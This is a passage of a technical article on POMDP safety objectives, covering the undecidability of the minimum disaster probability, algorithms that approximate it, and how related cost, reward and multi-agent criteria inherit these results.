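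The lottery system isn't strongly revealing, because the automaton's ordinary moves stay hidden. For strongly revealing systems, *Revealing POMDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) gives an exponential-time algorithm for "quantitative analysis", which covers avoidance as well as richer objectives. Bovy and Probine's paper accordingly lists the class as decidable, but the algorithm only computes the best probability, p*, to within any given error. It can determine whether p* is above or below a threshold if the two differ, but it can't confirm that they are equal.

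Strong revelation doesn't make the zero-risk question any easier to decide. Asadi, Chatterjee and Lurie (2026) take an arbitrary avoidance problem and add two kinds of transition, one that reveals the new state and one that visibly returns the system to its start. If the original problem has a policy without risk, so does the new one. If it has none, the agent faces some risk after every return to the start, and disaster is certain in the long run. The minimum disaster probability is therefore either 0 or 1, and deciding which is EXPTIME-hard.

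Exact numerical thresholds become decidable if chance affects only the initial state, so that the state and the action fully determine the next state and the signal. Each of the n possible initial states then either leads to one known present state or is ruled out by the signals. There are therefore at most (n + 1)ⁿ possible beliefs, so the belief MDP is finite and the linear program for observed states gives p* exactly. In the corridor, there would be at most 64 beliefs if cell 1 were not slippery.

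The table lists the results for avoidance, except where it names another objective.

| What changes | Status | Complexity | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent sees the state | Decidable | Polynomial time | Linear program above |
| Zero risk, POMDP | Decidable | EXPTIME-complete | Junges and colleagues (2020), Asadi and colleagues (2026) |
| Zero risk, blind agent | Decidable | PSPACE-complete | Program-writing argument above |
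| Any risk below 1 | Decidable | EXPTIME-complete | *What is Decidable about Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with ω-Regular Objectives*, Belly and colleagues |
| Deadline, observed state (expected reward) | Decidable | Polynomial time | Bovy and colleagues |
| Deadline, blind agent (expected reward) | Decidable | NP-complete | Bovy and colleagues |
| Deadline, POMDP (expected reward) | Decidable | PSPACE-complete | Bovy and colleagues |
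| At most k memory states | Decidable | NP-hard, in PSPACE | Junges and colleagues (2017), Vlassis and colleagues |
| Finite memory of any size | Undecidable | – | Lottery system |
| Weakly revealing signals | Undecidable | – | Lottery system with announced endings |
| Strongly revealing signals | Approximable; the algorithm leaves p* = τ unsettled | Exponential time for a given error | Asadi and colleagues (2025) |
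| Chance affects only the initial state | Decidable | At most exponential time | Finite belief MDP |

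## Can the smallest achievable risk be approximated?

An algorithm can compute p* to within any error above zero, even though no algorithm can decide in every case whether p* is below a threshold. Given a POMDP, a starting state and an error such as 0.001, the approximation algorithm returns a number that differs from p* by at most 0.001. Bertrand and colleagues first published this result in 2025 and give the full proof in the 2026 version of their paper. The gap theorem of Condon and Lipton rules out such an algorithm for the highest probability of reaching a goal.

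### Why the simple bounds may never meet

The n-step risk pn is a lower bound on p*. Counting every run that isn't yet permanently safe as a failure gives an upper bound. If the two bounds always converged to the same value, an algorithm could approximate p* by increasing n until they were close enough.

They don't always converge. In the one-action system from Bertrand and colleagues, with the probabilities used earlier, each step from the risky state q2 leads to disaster with probability 1/3 and back to q2 with probability 1/3. The probability d of disaster from q2 therefore satisfies d = 1/3 + d/3, so d = 1/2. The harmless state q1 is as likely as q2 after the first signal, so p* = 1/4.

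The lower bounds for the first four steps are 0, 1/6, 2/9 and 13/54, and they tend to 1/4. The upper bound is 1 at every step. After n signals, the belief gives q1 probability (3ⁿ − 1)/(3ⁿ + 1), which is always less than 1, so the agent can never rule out disaster. The upper bound therefore counts every run as a failure, including the three quarters of runs in which disaster never happens.

### Treating nearly safe beliefs as safe

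Bertrand and colleagues solve this by ignoring small risks. Their algorithm first uses the zero-risk procedure to find every support from which the agent can avoid disaster with certainty. It then picks a small number e and counts a belief as safe if the belief puts at least 1 − e of its probability on one of these supports. Finally, it modifies the system so that whenever the agent would reach such a belief, it goes to a new absorbing safe state instead.

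Bertrand and colleagues use e = 1/8 in their example. The only zero-risk support is {q1}, so a belief counts as safe once q1 has probability at least 7/8. The probabilities of q1 after one, two and three signals are 1/2, 4/5 and 13/14, so the agent's belief first counts as safe after the third signal. The modified system has five states: the start, the first two beliefs, the bad state and the safe state. Its disaster probability is 1/6 + 1/18 = 2/9, and both bounds equal this value after three steps.

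The true value, 1/4, is higher by 1/36 because the modified system leaves out the risk at the third belief. The agent reaches that belief with probability 7/9, and the risk there is 1/14 × 1/2 = 1/28.

Let p*(e) be the minimum disaster probability of the modified system. Ignoring a risk can only lower the total, so p*(e) is at most p*. It is also at least p* − e. To see this, let the agent follow the best policy for the modified system until it reaches a belief that counts as safe, and then act as if the state were certainly in the zero-risk support. This assumption is right with probability at least 1 − e, and in that case disaster never happens. If a signal arrives that the assumption rules out, the agent can do anything, because the e already allows for disaster in that case.

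The table gives the results for the one-action system with three values of e.

| e | Signals before the belief counts as safe | p*(e), lower bound on p* | p*(e) + e, upper bound on p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 3 | 0.2222 | 0.3472 |
| 0.01 | 5 | 0.2469 | 0.2569 |
| 0.0001 | 10 | 0.24999 | 0.25009 |

An algorithm can always check whether a zero-risk support holds enough of a belief's probability. Counting a belief as safe if its minimum risk is at most e might seem more natural, but an algorithm can't check that condition in general, because deciding whether it holds is the undecidable problem again.

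When the agent has a choice of actions, ignoring small risks can change which policy looks best. In the look-or-choose example, where p* = 0.28, two agreeing signals raise the probability of one state to 16/17, or about 0.94. With e = 0.1, this belief counts as safe. The best policy in the modified system is then to keep looking until the signals for one state outnumber those for the other by two. Its risk is 0.2565 in the modified system and 0.3002 in the real one, so p* lies between these two numbers.

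With e = 0.05, the belief at 16/17 no longer counts as safe, and choosing there carries a risk of 1/17. The best policy is now to look once and choose, which has a risk of 0.28 in both systems.

### Why every other belief is dangerous

The agent can't stay forever among beliefs that don't count as safe and still have a good chance of avoiding disaster, because all these beliefs have a risk above some fixed positive number. If it could, the modification would not help.

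Let N be the number of states and ν the smallest positive transition probability. Take any belief that doesn't count as safe, and set aside the states to which it gives a probability below e/N. Their total probability is less than e, so the remaining states have a total probability of more than 1 − e. If the remaining states formed a zero-risk support, the belief would count as safe. Since it doesn't, every policy has a positive probability of disaster from that support.

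This probability can't be arbitrarily small, by a lemma of Belly and colleagues. The zero-risk procedure deletes at least one support in every round until it stops, so it deletes the support formed by the remaining states within 2ᴺ rounds. Whatever the agent does, some path then leads from one of these states to the bad state in at most 2ᴺ steps. The path's starting state has a probability of at least e/N, and each step has a probability of at least ν. The risk from the belief is therefore at least

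β = (e/N) · ν^(2ᴺ).

Bertrand and colleagues use a smaller constant, which does the same job.

An agent that stays among these beliefs faces a risk of at least β in every block of 2ᴺ steps. The probability that it is still there after k blocks is at most (1 − β)ᵏ, which tends to zero. With probability 1, a run of the modified system therefore ends in disaster or in the safe state. Bertrand and colleagues call systems with this kind of property "decisive". The upper and lower bounds differ only because of runs that have not yet ended, so the gap between them tends to zero.

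The algorithm stops when the bounds for the modified system are at most e apart. If the lower bound is then L, we have

L ≤ p* ≤ L + 2e,

so to compute p* to within 0.001, it uses e = 0.0005. It also produces a policy whose risk is at most L + 2e. This policy follows the best plan for the steps examined and switches to a zero-risk policy when it reaches a belief that counts as safe.

β is nearly useless as an estimate of running time. The one-action system has four states and a smallest transition probability of 1/3, so for e = 1/8 the formula gives a β of about 1 in 1.4 billion. But any belief over q1 and q2 that doesn't count as safe gives q2 a probability above 1/8, and therefore has a risk above 1/16. For ten states and a smallest transition probability of 0.1, β is below 10⁻¹⁰²⁴. The algorithm can stop as soon as the bounds are close, so it doesn't need to run for as long as β implies,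 but a large system may still require far more steps than any computer can examine.

### Why the method fails for goals

When the agent wants to reach a goal, nothing forces it to act. In the system where the agent can wait or act, the lower bound on the best chance of reaching the goal is 1/2 after any number of steps. The upper bound is 1, because an agent that has waited for n steps could still reach the goal. Waiting does not reduce the agent's chance of reaching the goal, so the two bounds never meet.

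When the agent sees the state and there are finitely many states, Bertrand and colleagues avoid this problem with a different calculation. They take all the states the agent can reach within n steps and solve that finite system over unlimited time. This doesn't work in general for POMDPs, where each step may lead to new beliefs.

The lemma about positive risks has no counterpart for goals either. Belly and colleagues point out that if policies can make the probability of staying safe arbitrarily close to 1, some policy makes it exactly 1. This isn't true of goals, as the example with free looks showed. Deciding whether some policy reaches the goal with probability 1 is EXPTIME-complete, but no algorithm can decide whether policies can make that probability arbitrarily close to 1.

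In some restricted classes of POMDP, an algorithm can approximate the highest achievable probability of reaching a goal. *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs* (2026) covers systems in which the current state, the action and the signal together determine the next state. Its algorithm has to detect sets of belief supports within which the agent can circle forever, and it handles those sets separately.

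Bertrand and colleagues find a similar contrast between avoidance and goals in programs that communicate over channels that randomly lose messages. The channels can hold any number of messages, so these systems have infinitely many states. But with probability 1 the channels become empty again and again, and an algorithm can approximate the minimum disaster probability without modification. It is still unknown whether an algorithm can approximate the highest probability of reaching a goal in all such systems.

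It may seem surprising that the gap theorem doesn't carry over to avoidance, since the lottery turned the emptiness problem into an avoidance problem. The lottery preserves which side of 1/2 the risk falls on, but it shrinks the gap. Suppose that an automaton accepts a word of 1,000 letters with probability 0.99 and that the process ends at each letter with probability 0.1. An agent that plays this word has a risk of

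1/2 − 0.9¹⁰⁰⁰ × 0.49,

which is less than 10⁻⁴⁶ below 1/2. A longer word would bring it even closer. Any other proof that avoidance is undecidable must also involve arbitrarily small gaps. If it kept the yes and no cases a fixed distance apart, the approximation algorithm could distinguish them.

### When the search never halts

We can try to answer the threshold question by running the approximation algorithm with errors of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, stopping when the interval that contains p* lies entirely above or entirely below τ. If p* differs from τ, the interval eventually becomes short enough and the search halts with the right answer. If p* = τ, every interval contains τ and the search never halts.

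The lower bounds pn already made "p* is above τ" semi-decidable, and the approximation algorithm makes "p* is below τ" semi-decidable too. "p* equals τ" can't be semi-decidable as well, because we could then decide the threshold problem by running all three searches side by side, and no algorithm can decide it.

In the lottery system for the pairs A = (1, 12) and B = (21, 1), p* is about 7.7 × 10⁻⁷ below 1/2. An error of 7 × 10⁻⁷ is small enough to prove that some policy has a risk below 1/2. For the single pair (1, 11), which has no solution, p* is exactly 1/2. The intervals then keep shrinking around 1/2, but no finite number of them rules out a value slightly below 1/2.

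No algorithm can compute, from the POMDP and the threshold, a positive number g such that p* either equals τ or differs from it by at least g. If one could, we could approximate p* with an error below g/2 and decide whether some policy keeps the risk below τ, which is undecidable. When the agent sees the state, an algorithm can compute such a g, because p* is then part of the solution to a system of linear equations with known rational coefficients. This limits how large the denominator of p* can be, and therefore how close p* can come to τ without equaling it.

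The strict version of the question is equivalent to the halting problem, meaning that a method for solving either would solve the other. An algorithm for the strict question would solve Post's problem and hence the halting problem. Conversely, an algorithm for the halting problem would solve the strict question, because the strict question is semi-decidable. The non-strict version is equivalent in the same way to the question of whether a program runs forever.

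If a designer can accept a risk slightly above the limit, an algorithm can always either find an acceptable policy or show that no policy meets the limit. Suppose the limit is 0.01 but a risk of 0.011 is still acceptable. The algorithm computes a number L such that L ≤ p* ≤ L + 0.0005. If L is above 0.01, no policy meets the limit. Otherwise, the algorithm returns an acceptable policy, with a risk of at most 0.0105. If p* is exactly 0.01, the algorithm returns such a policy but doesn't determine whether any policy meets the 0.01 limit.

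### Relative error

An estimate with an additive error of 0.001 is of little use when the risk may be 0.0001 or 0.00001. A designer may then prefer to bound the relative error, for example with an estimate of p* that is at most 10% too low.

This is also possible in principle. The zero-risk procedure first determines whether p* is 0. If it isn't, the lemma of Belly and colleagues gives a positive lower bound on p*. For a system with N states that starts in a known state, this bound is

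ν^(2ᴺ − 1).

An additive error of 10% of this number is at most 10% of p*. In practice, the algorithm can ignore the formula and keep halving the additive error until that error is at most 10% of L, the lower bound on p* it has found. The halving eventually stops because p* is positive. The same method gives a small relative error for 1 − p*, the best probability of staying safe, because an algorithm can also decide whether p* is below 1.

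The lower bound on positive risks is extremely small, and some systems have risks of that order. Suppose the agent has to write the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on in binary, with ten digits each. As in the proof that the blind zero-risk problem is PSPACE-hard, the system secretly picks one digit position at the start and checks only that position. An error there leads to disaster, and so does writing 1,023, which is ten ones in binary. After each number, the process ends safely with probability 1/2.

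An agent that counts correctly reaches 1,023 only if the process continues 1,023 times in a row, which happens with probability about 10⁻³⁰⁸. The agent can't reduce the risk to zero by miscounting, because the system checks the incorrect digit with probability at least 1/10. The minimum risk is therefore positive but no larger than about 10⁻³⁰⁸, even though the system needs fewer than a thousand states.

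With any practical additive error, an estimate of p* for this system is indistinguishable from 0. With a relative error of 10%, the algorithm would have to examine enough steps to detect an event with a probability of about 10⁻³⁰⁸. Few designers would need to distinguish a risk of 10⁻³⁰⁸ from one of 10⁻³⁰⁹.

### What Madani and colleagues claimed about approximation

The abstracts of the two papers that proved that avoidance is undecidable seem to conflict with this algorithm. In 1999, Madani and colleagues listed state-avoidance models among the undecidable problems and added that the results "apply to corresponding approximation problems as well". The 2003 abstract limited this claim to problems with "undiscounted objective functions". Avoidance is undiscounted, so either abstract could suggest that no algorithm can approximate p*.

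The abstracts don't define approximation or list the undiscounted objectives that the claim covers, so it's unclear from them whether Madani and colleagues meant to include avoidance. If approximation means computing p* to within a given additive or relative error, the claim is false for avoidance. It would be true in a weaker sense, if approximation meant deciding whether, for every δ > 0, some policy has a risk below τ + δ. The answer is yes exactly when p* ≤ τ, so this is the non-strict threshold question, which is undecidable.

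The 1999 sentence is also too broad for discounted reward, another objective on its list, if approximating means coming within a fixed amount of the best value, as it usually does. With a discount factor of 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, everything after the first 66 steps adds less than 0.01 to the total. An algorithm can therefore find the best total to within 0.01 by solving the problem for only those 66 steps. The 2003 wording leaves out discounted rewards, but it doesn't distinguish avoidance from the other undiscounted objectives.

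The claim follows from the gap theorem for goals. It also follows for total reward, which includes reaching a goal as a special case, and for average reward, because the agent can receive 1 at every step after it reaches the goal. Bertrand and colleagues cite the 2003 paper for the gap theorem and observe that the known results leave open whether one can approximate the minimum risk. Most plausibly, the claim was about objectives to which the gap carries over, but the abstracts are worded more broadly.

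Other undiscounted objectives also differ in whether their optimal value can be approximated. *Optimal Cost Almost-sure Reachability in POMDPs* (Chatterjee, Chmelík and colleagues, 2014) studies an agent that must reach a target with probability 1 at the lowest expected total cost. The paper proves that approximating this cost is undecidable if the costs can be any integers, but gives an algorithm for positive costs. *Ergodic Unobservable MDPs* (2024) covers a class of blind systems in which the agent maximises its long-run average reward. As with avoidance, the approximation problem is decidable for this class, but the exact problem is undecidable.

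### What current tools compute

Practical tools use similar bounds but try to avoid examining every history. *Verification of indefinite-horizon POMDPs* (Bork, Junges and colleagues, 2020) describes a method for Storm, an open-source program that checks the properties of probabilistic systems. The paper starts with the case where the policy belongs to an adversary, such as an intruder trying to reach a restricted area under surveillance. The aim is to show that no policy reaches the bad state with a probability above some threshold, so the tool has to bound the largest probability of disaster rather than the smallest.

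One of their examples has nine states and five possible observations. An adversary that sees the state can reach the target with certainty. An adversary that reacts only to its latest observation succeeds with probability at most 0.58, and one that also remembers its first step can reach about 0.64. Some policy achieves 0.65, but none achieves 0.7. Finding good policies isn't enough to prove that 0.7 is out of reach, because a better one might always exist. Bork and colleagues make the same objection to methods that rely on a deadline or limited memory. They also reject discounting for some safety analyses, because it gives less weight to late disasters.

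To prove that no better policy exists, the method replaces the infinite belief MDP with a finite one built on a finite set of beliefs, called a grid. When the agent would arrive at a belief outside the grid, the method moves it to a random nearby grid belief instead, with probabilities chosen so that the weighted average of the grid beliefs is the original belief. This amounts to giving the agent an extra signal that indicates which grid belief is correct. Extra information can't reduce the largest disaster probability the agent can achieve, so the finite MDP gives an upper bound on that probability.

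The method also works in the other direction, as Bork and colleagues note. For an agent that wants to avoid disaster, extra information can only reduce the minimum risk, so the finite system gives a lower bound on p*. In the look-or-choose example, let the grid contain only the belief 1/2 and the two beliefs in which the agent knows the state. After one look, the likelier state has probability 4/5. The method replaces this belief with certainty about that state, with probability 0.6, or a return to 1/2, with probability 0.4. If v is the minimum risk in the finite system, then

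v = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.4v,

which gives v ≈ 0.156. This is a valid lower bound but far below the true value of 0.28. Adding the two beliefs that give one state a probability of 4/5 raises the bound to exactly 0.28, with only five grid beliefs.

Bork and colleagues built a tool that combines the grid with cut-offs. When it stops exploring at a belief, it can use the result for an agent that sees the state, which is easy to compute. They point out that cut-offs alone work badly when beliefs converge slowly, because stopping doesn't show that the belief has settled. The tool refines its approximation automatically, and in their experiments it handled larger problems than an earlier tool based on the same grid idea. For the adversary's problem, however, the gap theorem implies that no method can guarantee close bounds for every system.

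The risk of any actual policy is an upper bound on p*. If the policy has finite memory, a program such as Storm can compute its risk exactly by solving linear equations. Finding a good policy is the difficult part. Chakraborty, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) construct policies by combining sampling and model checking through learning in *Synthesizing POMDP Policies*. In the look-or-choose example, looking once and then choosing has a risk of 0.28. The five-belief grid gives a matching lower bound, which proves that p* = 0.28 without a search through longer histories.

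## Which other negative criteria inherit the result?

A designer may want to limit harm that comes in degrees, that recurs, or that is worth risking for enough reward. A criterion for limiting such harm is also undecidable if we can mechanically convert every avoidance problem into an instance of it with the same answer. An algorithm for the new criterion would then decide avoidance too. We only need to convert the avoidance problems for the lottery systems, because avoidance is already undecidable for them.

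To show that another criterion inherits the result, we have to rewrite the avoidance problem as a problem with that criterion. We can turn a problem with a deadline into an avoidance problem by making the system safe once the deadline has passed, but this doesn't show that the deadline problem is undecidable.

An algorithm can approximate p*, so rewriting the avoidance problem can't show that a criterion's best value is impossible to approximate. To show that, we have to rewrite the problem of reaching a goal, to which the gap theorem applies.

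A cost is a negative reward, so Madani and colleagues' 1999 theorem already covers the total, discounted and average cost of harm. Their abstract doesn't mention criteria that combine avoidance with a goal, a reward or a second agent.

### Total cost

If the agent incurs a cost of 1 on entering a bad state, the expected total cost is the disaster probability, so the threshold question for total cost is also undecidable. Whether an algorithm can approximate the lowest cost depends on how costs can accumulate.

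Suppose a robot's run can end in a minor accident that costs 1 or a crash that costs 50, and no run includes more than one of these. The approximation algorithm for p* still works if we replace zero-risk supports with zero-cost supports. Treating nearly safe beliefs as safe then underestimates the cost by at most 50e. The robot still can't stay among the other beliefs forever with positive probability, because its expected cost would then grow without limit, but the total never exceeds 50. The same argument works whenever the total cost of a run has a known limit.

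Without such a limit, no algorithm can decide whether the lowest expected total cost is even finite, although every cost is 0 or 1. To show this, we start with the automata from Gimbert and Oualhadj's construction, whose acceptance probabilities either come arbitrarily close to 1 or never exceed 1/2. A blind agent plays one word after another and ends each with "stop", which resets the automaton. At the start, the system secretly picks one of two tests, each with probability 1/2:

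- The first test charges 1 whenever the agent stops in a non-accepting state.
- The second test charges 1 for every letter, but at each stop it ends for good with probability 3/4.

An agent that stops only finitely often may face the second test forever, which makes its expected cost infinite, so it must stop infinitely often to keep that cost finite. But if the automaton accepts every word with probability at most 1/2, each stop under the first test costs at least 1/2 on average, and the total is again infinite.

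If the acceptance probabilities come arbitrarily close to 1, the agent can choose words with higher and higher acceptance probabilities. For its i-th word, it can repeat a good word of the original automaton i times per round, for i · 2ⁱ rounds. The failure probabilities then have a finite sum. Word length grows roughly like i² · 2ⁱ, but the probability that the second test is still running falls like 1/4ⁱ, so the expected cost of that test is also finite.

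Negative costs also rule out approximation. In the 2014 proof by Chatterjee and colleagues, the agent must eventually leave for a target, but it can first play a word of an automaton as often as it likes. The letters add nothing to the total cost. The end of each word has a cost of −1 if the automaton accepts and 1 if it doesn't. Leaving for the target has a cost of 1.

If the automaton accepts some word with probability 0.51, each repetition costs −0.02 on average, so an agent that plays that word 1,000 times and then leaves has an expected cost of −19. More repetitions reduce the expected cost without limit. If the automaton accepts no word with probability above 1/2, the agent does best by leaving at once, which costs 1. No algorithm can tell these cases apart, so none can approximate the lowest expected cost.

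Their approximation algorithm for positive costs works because every step before the target costs at least 1, so an agent can't keep the cost low while it delays. But the cost can be enormous. In one of their systems, the agent starts in one of several loops that look identical. With loops of 2, 3, 5 and 7 positions, the system has 20 states. Each move takes the agent to the next position with probability 1/2 and otherwise visibly returns it to the start. The agent can also press a button, which at the last position of a loop leads to the target half the time and back to the start otherwise. Pressing it anywhere else traps the agent forever.

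To be sure of avoiding the trap, the agent has to wait until it would be at the last position in all four loops. This first happens after 209 moves without a return to the start. Each attempt therefore succeeds with probability 1/2²¹⁰, and the expected number of steps is more than 10⁶³.

Even with positive costs, no algorithm can decide whether the lowest cost is below a threshold. Let each letter cost 1 and lead to the target with probability 0.1. Let stopping cost 9 in an accepting state and 11 in any other state. If the automaton accepts a word of n letters with probability p, an agent that plays it and stops has an expected cost of

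10 − 2 × 0.9ⁿ × (p − 1/2).

An agent that never stops has an expected cost of 10, so an agent can achieve an expected cost below 10 exactly when the automaton accepts some word with probability above 1/2.

### Discounted cost

Discounting changes how an agent ranks policies, so we can't simply discount the cost of a disaster and keep the same answer. But discounting can replace the lottery. Let each letter cost (1 − γ)/2, and let stopping cost 0 in an accepting state and 1 in any other. After the agent stops, it pays nothing more. The discounted cost of playing n letters and stopping is then

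(1 − γⁿ)/2 + γⁿ · (1 − p) = 1/2 − γⁿ · (p − 1/2).

This is the formula for disaster probability in the lottery system, with γ in place of 1 − c. With γ = 0.9, playing A, then B, and then stopping has a cost of 0.49999923, the same as the disaster probability for c = 0.1. Never stopping has a cost of exactly 1/2. The threshold question is therefore undecidable, as Madani and colleagues had proved for discounted reward.

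Boutilier and colleagues write that finding a "near-optimal" solution to the discounted problem is also undecidable. If near-optimal means within a fixed amount of the best value, this is wrong for the same reason as the 1999 claim about approximation. Solving the problem over a long enough finite horizon gives such a solution. The required horizon grows quickly as γ approaches 1. For costs between 0 and 1 and an error of 0.01, it is 66 steps at γ = 0.9 and 917 at γ = 0.99.

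### Time spent in bad states

Some bad states are temporary, such as an outage in a computer network. A designer might limit the long-run share of time that the system spends in bad states, or require that it be in them at only finitely many steps. In the special case where bad states are absorbing, a run with a disaster spends a long-run share of 1 in them, and any other run spends a share of 0. The expected share and the probability of being in a bad state infinitely often therefore both equal the disaster probability, so both criteria inherit undecidability.

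No algorithm can approximate either value, even for systems in which every state is bad except an absorbing goal. If the agent reaches the goal, the system is in bad states only finitely often, so their long-run share is 0. If it never reaches the goal, the system is always in a bad state. Minimising either quantity therefore means maximising the chance of reaching the goal, so the gap theorem applies. *What is Decidable about Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with ω-Regular Objectives* similarly shows that no algorithm can decide whether policies can make the probability of only finitely many visits to bad states arbitrarily close to 1.

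An expected share of 1/2 can mean that every run is bad half the time, or that half of the runs are always bad and the rest never are. Chatterjee and Chmelík (2013), in *POMDPs under Probabilistic Semantics*, therefore consider limits that must hold in almost every run. They ask, in effect, whether some policy makes the long-run share of bad time 0 with probability 1. This question is undecidable, unlike the zero-risk question for avoidance.

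The question becomes EXPTIME-complete if the agent must have finite memory. Chatterjee and Chmelík prove that if any finite-memory policy works, so does one with at most 2^(3n + m) memory states, where n is the number of states and m the number of actions. For five states and two actions, the limit is 131,072. The agent may need to remember more than its current belief support. If the designer allows some bad time but wants its share below, say, 10% with probability 1, the question is undecidable even for finite-memory policies.

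Better signals help to some extent. *The Complexity of Approximating the Value in Revealing POMDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and Lurie, 2026) considers policies for revealing POMDPs that keep the belief support within certain families of supports. Within each family, the best average over n steps converges at a known rate to a value that doesn't depend on the starting belief. An algorithm can therefore approximate the best long-run average of such policies in exponential time.

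### When the agent has to finish

Junges and colleagues define a problem in which the agent must, with probability above a threshold, reach a goal without first entering a bad state. An agent that avoids bad states by waiting forever therefore fails. The ordinary problem of reaching a goal is the special case with no bad states, so the threshold question is undecidable here too, and no algorithm can approximate the best probability.

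We can also keep disaster probability as the objective but allow only policies that end in success or disaster with probability 1. In the original planning problem with a "stop" action, the agent could avoid all risk by never stopping, but now it must eventually stop. Its lowest risk is therefore 1 minus the least upper bound of the automaton's acceptance probabilities. By the gap theorem, no algorithm can distinguish a lowest risk of at most 0.01 from one of at least 0.99.

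It matters whether the policy or the system guarantees that the process ends. In the lottery system, the process ends with probability 1 whatever the agent does, so requiring it to end excludes no policies, and an algorithm can still approximate the lowest risk.

Adding a cost for each step also discourages waiting. In a modified version of the example with free looks, the agent must eventually choose, each step now costs 1, and a disaster costs another 1,000. The table shows the expected cost if the agent looks until the signals for one state outnumber those for the other by a given lead.

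| Lead | Disaster probability | Expected number of looks | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.00389 | 6.61 | 11.51 |
| 5 | 0.00098 | 8.32 | 10.29 |
| 6 | 0.00024 | 10.00 | 11.24 |

The agent does best with a lead of five. In problems of this kind, every step costs at least 1 and the task must end, so Chatterjee and colleagues' algorithm can approximate the lowest cost. But the designer has to decide how many steps of delay are as bad as a disaster.

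### Rewards under a cap on risk

A designer may want the agent to earn as much reward as possible while keeping its probability of disaster below a cap. If every reward is 0, all policies earn the same, and the problem becomes deciding whether any policy satisfies the cap. This is the policy-existence problem for avoidance, so the capped problem is undecidable too.

Random policies can do better than fixed ones when risk is capped. Suppose the office robot has only two fixed plans. Staying in the mail room earns nothing and carries no risk, while delivering mail earns 5 and carries a risk of 0.02. If the cap allows a risk of at most 0.01, a robot limited to fixed plans has to stay in the mail room. If it can toss a coin once at the start to choose between the plans, it earns 2.5 on average, and its overall risk is 0.01.

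If rewards are discounted and the designer can accept a risk slightly above the cap, an algorithm can find a nearly optimal policy. It first picks a horizon after which the remaining rewards hardly matter. For each belief the agent can have at that point, it estimates the minimum risk from then on. It then solves a finite linear program to find the randomised plan that earns the most up to the horizon while keeping the total estimated risk within the cap. After the horizon, the agent minimises risk.

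Suppose the risk estimates are never too high and at most 0.001 too low. If the linear program has no solution, no policy satisfies the cap. If it has one, the resulting policy exceeds the cap by at most 0.001 and earns almost as much as any policy that satisfies the cap. Without discounting, this method can fail because the reward may come from reaching a goal at any time in the future. For example, if there are no bad states, every policy satisfies the cap, but the gap theorem still rules out an approximation.

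### Is every policy safe?

So far, the agent has been free to choose a safe policy. If the designer doesn't control the agent, it may matter more whether every policy keeps the risk within a limit. In the system where the agent can wait or act, waiting carries no risk and acting carries a risk of 1/2, so some policy keeps the risk below 0.3, but not every policy does.

This question concerns the largest probability of disaster, so we can treat disaster as the goal. The threshold question is therefore undecidable, as Bertrand and colleagues note, and by the gap theorem no algorithm can approximate that probability either.

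If some policy exceeds the limit, it does so within a finite number of steps, so an algorithm can confirm that such a policy exists. No algorithm can confirm that every policy stays within the limit whenever this is true, because the two algorithms together would decide an undecidable question.

If the limit is zero, a search of the system's graph can answer the question in polynomial time, because every policy is free of risk exactly when no sequence of possible transitions leads from a possible initial state to a bad state. At the other extreme, whether policies can make disaster arbitrarily close to certain is undecidable, because this is the question about goals that Belly and colleagues describe.

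Bertrand and colleagues prove a similar result for their programs with lossy channels, even though the agent sees the whole state. No algorithm can decide whether policies for these programs can make disaster arbitrarily close to certain. The largest risk can be approximated if the program meets an extra condition, which an algorithm can check. Roughly, the program must not be able to go round a loop in which it sends messages but receives none while disaster is still possible.

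### A risk limit at each time step

Another criterion requires the probability of being in a bad state to stay within a limit at every time step. If bad states are absorbing, this probability never falls, and it tends to the disaster probability. It therefore stays within the limit at every step exactly when the disaster probability does, so deciding whether the criterion can be met is equivalent to the non-strict avoidance question, which is undecidable.

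If the system can leave bad states, the question is difficult even for a Markov chain, which is a system without actions. Chatterjee and Doyen (2021), in *Stochastic Processes with Expected Stopping Time*, describe the problem of deciding whether the expected value of a Markov chain is above 1 at some time step, where each state has a value of 0, 1 or 2. If we treat a state with value z as bad with probability z/2 on each visit, the problem becomes deciding whether the probability of being in a bad state ever exceeds 1/2.

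Chatterjee and Doyen recall that this problem is at least as hard as the Positivity problem, which is to decide whether some power of a given integer matrix has a positive number in its first row and second column. Nobody knows whether the Positivity problem is decidable. An algorithm for it would also solve the Skolem problem, which is to decide whether that number is ever zero and has been open for more than eight decades. The Markov chain question is hard only when the expected value tends to exactly 1, so equality causes the difficulty here, as it does with avoidance.

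A designer could instead limit the immediate risk of each action, given the agent's current belief. This doesn't limit the total risk in the same way, because many small risks can add up. No published proof seems to settle whether an algorithm can decide if some policy respects such a limit forever. It also seems to be unproven whether an algorithm can approximate the lowest achievable limit on the probability of being in a bad state when the system can leave bad states.

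### Choosing what to observe

*What should be observed for optimal reward in POMDPs?* (2024) studies a designer who can choose what the agent observes, up to a given number of distinct observations. It proves that no algorithm can decide whether some choice keeps the lowest expected cost at or below a threshold. The proof converts a POMDP into a design problem with extra initial states and labels on the actions. The labels make the cost infinite unless the designer chooses the original observations.

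Avoidance has a simpler proof. If the designer may use only one observation, the agent learns nothing from it, so the problem is avoidance for a blind agent. An algorithm can still approximate the lowest risk by estimating p* for each of the finitely many ways to assign observations to states.

### Several agents

The threshold question is also undecidable for teams whose members each receive their own signals, because a single agent is a team of one. With two agents, even the zero-risk question becomes undecidable. We can show this with a standard argument about distributed programs.

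In each round, the system gives both agents the same random number of ticks, but sometimes gives one of them an extra tick. Each agent must then write out, symbol by symbol, the situation a certain computer program reaches after that agent's number of ticks, counting one step per tick. The system compares the two texts as the agents write them. If the agents heard the same number of ticks, the texts must match. If one agent heard an extra tick, its text must describe the situation one step after the other's. An agent that heard no ticks must write the program's initial situation. Any error leads to disaster, and so does a text in which the program has halted.

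Neither agent knows whether the other heard an extra tick. If they tolerate no risk, they have to write out the program's actual run, and they can do so forever only if the program never halts.

This construction also rules out approximation if, after each symbol, the system has some chance of ending the round and visibly starting a new one. If the program halts, every round carries at least some fixed risk of disaster, so the minimum probability of disaster over the long run is 1. If the program doesn't halt, the minimum is 0. An algorithm that could estimate this minimum to within 0.4 would therefore solve the halting problem.

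### Quantum POMDPs

In a quantum POMDP, the system has a quantum state, and the agent acts by performing quantum operations and measurements. These can reproduce the random transitions and signals of any ordinary POMDP, so the threshold question is also undecidable for quantum POMDPs. The approximation algorithm for p* doesn't apply directly, because it requires finitely many belief supports. No published proof seems to settle whether an algorithm can approximate the minimum disaster probability in every quantum POMDP.

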